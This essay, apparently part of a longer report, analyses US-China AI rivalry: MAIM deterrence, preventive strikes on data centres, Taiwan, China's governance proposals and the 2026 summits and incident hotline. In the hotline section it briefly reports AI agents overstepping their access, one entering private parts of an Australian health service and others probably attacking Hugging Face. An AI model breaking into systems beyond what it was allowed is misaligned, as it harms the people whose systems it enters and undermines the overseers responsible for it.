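MAIM assumes that the country falling behind will attack to prevent a monopoly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which a country might start a preventive war, which is meant to stop an unfavourable change in power before it happens. Burdette and Demelash think such a war is unlikely overall, but more likely to be started by a country trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than by one trying to prevent a monopoly.

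There are good reasons to expect this. A country with a monopoly would know that the technology worked, could use it to plan the attack, and would have an existing advantage to lose, whereas a country that was behind would have to risk war based on a forecast.

If Burdette and Demelash are right, an American victory in the race would not end the danger of war. America would have to decide what to do about each country that later came close to building AGI, and some of its leaders would want to attack, as a few Americans wanted to during the atomic monopoly of the 1940s. Aschenbrenner proposes that America promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but it would find that promise hard to keep if China's next data centre threatened America's monopoly on AGI.

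The finished version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also describes the beliefs that make an attack most likely. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. MAIM depends on largely the same beliefs. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies will work out the stakes for themselves, but a government that adopted MAIM would still be announcing that it held the beliefs that make an attack most likely.

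*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, in exercises with American participants, those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it favoured a more aggressive response. Carrying out that response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes.

By August 2026, the American think tank CNAS (2026) had published a report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, that urged Washington to study ways to stop China from reaching AGI first. The options ranged from diplomacy and theft to bombing Chinese data centres, possibly before China had AGI. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea of striking data centres because of what they might do in future "the height of recklessness".

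The CNAS report itself gives a good reason for patience, because Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. Its owner would still have to find uses for it that worked and were worth the cost. If that takes years, America would have time to respond after China built AGI, and a strike beforehand would risk nuclear war to prevent Chinese dominance that might not happen. China could also use Stokes's reasoning to justify attacking American data centres, which are closer to producing AGI than its own.

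In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The comparison is less encouraging now because the United States and Iran have since gone to war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks were part of the wider war, not an attempt to stop an AI project, but they showed that data centres are already military targets. China could do far more damage than Iran, which has no nuclear weapons.

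### Exposed or resilient?

Some of MAIM's critics would make AI projects harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for an AI industry that could survive an attack and keep working. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower was confident that its submarines and other protected weapons would survive a first strike and let it respond, so neither had to strike first for fear of losing its forces. MAIM would leave AI projects exposed, which rewards attacking first.

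If American AI research were resilient enough to survive any attack, however, China could not stop an American bid for monopoly. Beijing would therefore see defensive protection as preparation for dominance, as Jervis's security dilemma predicts. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. This addresses China's fear better, but it requires some of the trust that MAIM was designed to do without.

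Abecassis would keep the threat of force but move the trigger much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors can find factories and count chips more easily than they can judge how much research an AI is doing. An early trigger would also leave time to negotiate before anyone was close to superintelligence. But countries would have to delay many useful kinds of AI along with the dangerous ones, which would be hard to reconcile with the paper's emphasis on competitiveness.

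### Taiwan

A contest over chips would centre on Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's AI processors. China's claim to the island long predates the competition over AI, but AI gives China another motive to use force, because blockading Taiwan or destroying TSMC's factories would slow American AI without an attack on American soil.

A blockade would be a poor way to stop a recursion that had already begun, because American data centres would keep the chips they had and the shortage might take months to matter. A blockade imposed years earlier would do more to stop America from accumulating compute, but China would then be risking war over a danger that was still distant. The Cairo Review essay warns that treating AI as a winner-take-all race makes such a conflict more likely.

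American policy can both strengthen and weaken China's incentive to act against Taiwan. The more successfully Washington keeps Taiwanese-made chips from China, the less China would lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped working. If America made more chips at home, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend, a blockade of Taiwan would hurt the country less and China would gain less by trying one. But America would also have less reason to defend Taiwan.

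Abecassis uses Taiwan as an example of ordinary deterrence. Washington does not say whether it would fight for the island, but everyone would recognise the trigger, a large-scale attack. A dispute over AI could begin less obviously, for example if China stopped ships and aircraft leaving Taiwan to search them for advanced chips but let food and fuel through. Washington would have to decide whether this was the start of an invasion, an attempt to slow American AI, or a customs dispute it could settle without war.

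## China's multipolar programme and the 2026 talks with Washington

The two governments could also try to agree on limits without threatening each other's data centres. Since 2023, China has published proposals for governing AI worldwide. In 2026 its leader, Xi Jinping, met Donald Trump in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create the incident hotline.

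### What Beijing proposes

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme. It says that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also says that developers should test systems according to their risk and keep them under human control, that suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they sell, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. China also objected to technological monopolies and to exclusive groups that keep others from developing AI. This was clearly aimed at the United States, which had restricted chip sales to China a year earlier. In the long term, China wanted an international institution within the United Nations framework,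 with a larger say for developing countries.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Trump published "Winning the Race". Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The plan's 13 points include helping poorer countries build data centres, sharing open-source models, agreeing on technical standards and working through the UN. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted the organisation that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, after Trump had flown back to Washington. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi called AI a "public good for the international community" and that Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as the organisation's home.

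In 2026 Xi made more practical offers. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and promised to help developing countries. At a summit of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. Both would compete with the American AI packages that Trump wants to export.

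Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan binds anyone, including China. They set no limit on how powerful a model may become and provide for no inspections or penalties.

### What "multipolar" means in Chinese usage

Chinese officials use "multipolar" to describe a political goal as well as a balance of power. China and Russia pledged in 1997 to promote a multipolar world, and since late 2023 Beijing has called for an "equal and orderly" one. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said in 2024 that "equal" means equal rights for countries of every size, and that a few powers must not monopolise world affairs. "Orderly" means that all countries keep to the UN Charter.

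If America and China each had superintelligence and neither could defeat the other, there would be a balance of power, but some 190 other countries might have no say. Chinese policy rejects such a world in principle, though China would be one of its two poles. China promises countries equal legal rights, but these would not give Kenya, for example, any more compute.

"Equal" also covers political systems. In Chinese usage, a multipolar world is one where no country may pressure another to become a democracy.

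### Whose interests the programme serves

One objection is that the programme would mainly increase Chinese influence. Countries that adopted Chinese open models and standards would be more likely to buy Chinese cloud services later, and an organisation based in Shanghai would probably be influenced by its host. The principles would also disadvantage America far more than China, because they condemn export controls, which protect America's main advantage.

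Another objection is that appeals to sovereignty shield repression. A rule against interfering in a country's internal affairs would bar outsiders from objecting to how police use AI in Xinjiang. A ban on manipulating public opinion gives a government that censors its citizens an excuse to block any foreign chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen massacre. The Chinese principles also call for human control without specifying which humans should have it, so they would be satisfied by the kind of system Aschenbrenner fears, a surveillance system that obeyed the Communist Party perfectly.

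Both objections are largely right about Beijing's motives, but a self-interested proposal can still help other people. A rule against unilateral cut-offs, for example, would have protected the foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 in June. Some of the programme is also uncontroversial. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI, and each government sponsored the other's resolution.

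A bigger problem is that China does not follow its own principles. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 to put pressure on the United States, and it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Smaller countries would have to rely on China's promise to respect their equality, just as China would have to rely on America's promises under the deal Aschenbrenner would offer it.

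### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, thinks most Americans misunderstand what China is trying to do. His paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" criticises the story of a US-China race for a decisive advantage. His "China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence" contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He worries that American policies meant to win the race could persuade China to join it, making the story true.

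In the same article, published by The Wire China, he also notes that American companies use the story of a race to demand more energy infrastructure, freedom from state laws and access to copyrighted data. Fear of losing a race to AGI reportedly helped motivate Biden's chip controls. Trump's officials seem more sceptical about AGI, but they still describe AI as a contest that only one side can win.

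Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about what China is doing now, not about whether a decisive lead is possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he finds it plausible that AI might one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

Official Chinese policy mostly supports him. According to Transformer, American alarm about a race began in 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on using AI, and aims for an adoption rate above 70 percent for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and above 90 percent by 2030. Xi told the Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. A government with these aims needs good, cheap models in factories and hospitals,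 and it can achieve the aims while China's best laboratory is half a year behind.

There is also evidence on the other side:

- **State support.** The Politburo called for attention to AGI in April 2023, although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI such as chatbots. The city of Beijing backs an institute whose declared purpose is to build general AI. The central government and state banks created a chip fund of about $47 billion in 2024, and a smaller AI fund followed in 2025.
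- **The laboratories' aims.** DeepSeek's founder says his company exists to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the head of Alibaba called AGI the company's main objective, and he has since announced that it will pursue superintelligence.
- **Military buying.** The USCC found that the armed forces want Nvidia's best processors, and Anthropic says they already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

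The military evidence is the weakest of these, because any modern army would want drone swarms and help with hacking, whether or not it believed in superintelligence. The chip fund would be just as useful for running ordinary AI across the economy. The laboratories' aims are harder to dismiss. American laboratories set out to build AGI years before Washington showed much interest, and DeepSeek could do the same with or without a national plan.

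Beijing restricted purchases of the H200 to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which is better evidence of its strategy than any speech. If it had expected a few months' lead to decide the future, it would have let its laboratories buy the best chips they could legally get. Instead it acted as if it expected a long competition. So Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that the Chinese state was not sprinting towards superintelligence, at least up to the spring of 2026. That could change quickly, because China already has the laboratories, and faster AI research since the summer may have persuaded its leaders that they have less time than they thought.

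### Three summits in seven months

The two governments had discussed AI before Trump returned to office. Both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nearly nine years. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The leaders also set up a Board of Trade, but only for "non-sensitive" goods. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, this limit appears to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls. A more hopeful assessment from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026)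 was that the visit had helped to bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue.

The AI talks began in September as part of the trade negotiations. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two sides met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They agreed on an AI dialogue led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and held its first session. Both men are trade negotiators with direct access to their presidents, so AI gets high-level attention, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks.

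Xi then came to Washington, and the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The leaders' public remarks had little in common. Xi said the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control and asked that they stop guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump had told the UN that America rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". As Xi went home, Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said America led by a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

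Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He also warned against illusions about how far American and Chinese interests differ.

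Six days later the Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips abroad, and two Chinese ministries protested. Xi and Trump still met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and repeated that people must always control the technology. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

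The most specific result came out the next day, in Bessent's interview with CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the two governments had ruled out starting any "major military operation" without "a human being involved". This covers more than Biden and Xi's promise about nuclear weapons. But both governments included that promise in their written accounts, while VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from Shenzhen contains the new one.

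Bessent also did not define "major" or "involved". An officer who approves a machine's plan after a five-second look could count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries specify which decisions people must make. The understanding also concerns the launch of an operation, so it would not clearly prevent a weapon from choosing its own targets once the operation had begun, which was one of the uses Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon.

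Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies at Trump's golf club in Miami, but they will probably achieve little on AI there. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, so tariffs will probably take up much of the meeting. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, also says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides may start with easy subjects to build trust.

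### One agreement in two versions

The governments published separate texts in September, and the differences begin with the name.

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
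| Topics | Risks and benefits. Bessent later added model testing and human control | Risks and benefits |
| Wider purpose | Reducing shared risks while America keeps its lead | A step towards global governance led by the UN |

Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes how the Chinese foreign ministry handled the disagreement over the term "super intelligence". Trump had written that Xi "seemed to like" it. The ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position, and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's story. The reply was tactful and harmless, but it leaves some room for confusion. Trump uses the term for all AI, while much of the argument over dominance is about a kind of AI that does not exist yet. An official who read only the American text might think the two governments were already negotiating about that kind of AI.

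The disagreement over the purpose of the talks matters more. China hopes they will lead towards the kind of institution that America has promised to block. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI to benefit everyone and said the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that he would not allow "any form of globalist regulation".

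The phrase "strategic stability" also has two meanings. In Cold War arms control it meant that neither side could gain by striking first, but Chinese officials and scholars apply it to the whole US-China relationship. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability. Discussion of an action plan on stability could therefore turn into an argument about Taiwan before it gets to AI.

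### What an incident alert would need

The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) listed these gaps on 17 November, when the governments still had not announced a date for that month's session. Two days later, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the governments would settle the details in the coming days.

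Experts have suggested very different thresholds for a call between Washington and Beijing. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI has said that in June one of its models entered private parts of an Australian government health statistics service, and that the company found no sign that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not.

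Chan's rule would produce fewer alerts, and each would get more attention. Triolo's rule would give a warning while an incident was still small, and would cover the cases most likely to look like espionage, where a quick explanation is most useful. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

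Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report its own accident but no reason to report its own attack, and the victim will wonder which one occurred. The channel can therefore help only if the country that receives an alert is ready to believe it. Sisson recommends reporting incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure quickly to the two leaders.

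Triolo also points out that both countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, since a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so even honest officials with a well-staffed hotline would have had nothing to report for most of that week.

An alert that explains how an AI system broke into a network also shows the other side how to do it. Since 2021 China has required companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours, and Microsoft has said it suspects that state hackers benefit from the rule. Triolo expects the channel to last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information. The safest start would be to report which system went wrong and whom it affected, without describing the method.

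### Does China cooperate only when America is far ahead?

Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal only once it has clearly lost the race.

China entered the 2026 talks with its best AI models only four to eight months behind America's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, says the gap is small enough for China to believe it can catch up. Trump thinks the American lead is two or three times as long. If Chinese leaders privately agreed with him, Aschenbrenner could still be right, but their decision to turn away Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that they were not desperate.

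China had also cooperated a little in 2023 and 2024, when Epoch AI's estimates of the gap were sometimes much larger. It signed a declaration, sent officials to a meeting and made a promise about nuclear weapons. That pattern does not suggest that a longer American lead makes China more cooperative.

However, China has had to give up little in anything it has agreed to so far. An alert about a runaway AI agent does not slow a Chinese laboratory's work. Aschenbrenner's prediction is about major concessions, such as letting inspectors into data centres or giving up the attempt to build superintelligence, and nobody has asked China for those. Washington could test the prediction by offering, while the gap between the two countries in AI is still small, a limit that applies equally to both.

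A country that is behind in AI also has a selfish reason to support limits, because limits hold the leader back more. Trump made this point when he said China wants to stop American progress because America is ahead. China has trailed the United States for as long as it has promoted AI governance, so nobody knows whether it would still want limits if it took the lead.

In 2026 the American lead had a clearer effect on the United States than on China. Trump gave the lead as his reason for sharing less. If other American leaders would reason the same way, a longer lead would make Washington less willing to offer China a deal just when, according to Aschenbrenner, China would be most willing to accept one.

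### Does pursuing dominance rule out cooperation?

Critics of dominance often predict that it will make cooperation impossible. Guo and Falcucci both gave warnings of this kind after Amodei's September essay.

Taken literally, the prediction failed within two weeks. The Trump administration openly says it wants global dominance, yet it agreed on the hotline. In November it tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still attended. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

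That remark also shows how limited the cooperation is, since the two governments have agreed only on things that don't change their competition. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, and that China's hope of catching up complicates any talks. He still values the dialogue because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University likewise sees a conversation about risks as the most realistic aim for now.

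The limits that Amodei and Tegmark want would be much harder to agree on, since each side would have to slow down somewhat and check that the other had done the same. The talks have not addressed this. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government needs only a little confidence that its rival will hold back, but the 2026 agreements would not provide even that.

Exchanging methods for testing models could do more than a hotline. If better tests shortened the delays caused by safety work, both countries could be more careful without falling behind. Chan thinks cooperation might begin with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could prevent even that.

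The Cold War suggests that small agreements can come well before large ones, and that neither requires a long lead. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, when America had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had more land-based ones than the United States. Both sides built thousands of weapons in the nine years between the two agreements. Amodei fears a disaster within a year, so he would not expect to have that much time.
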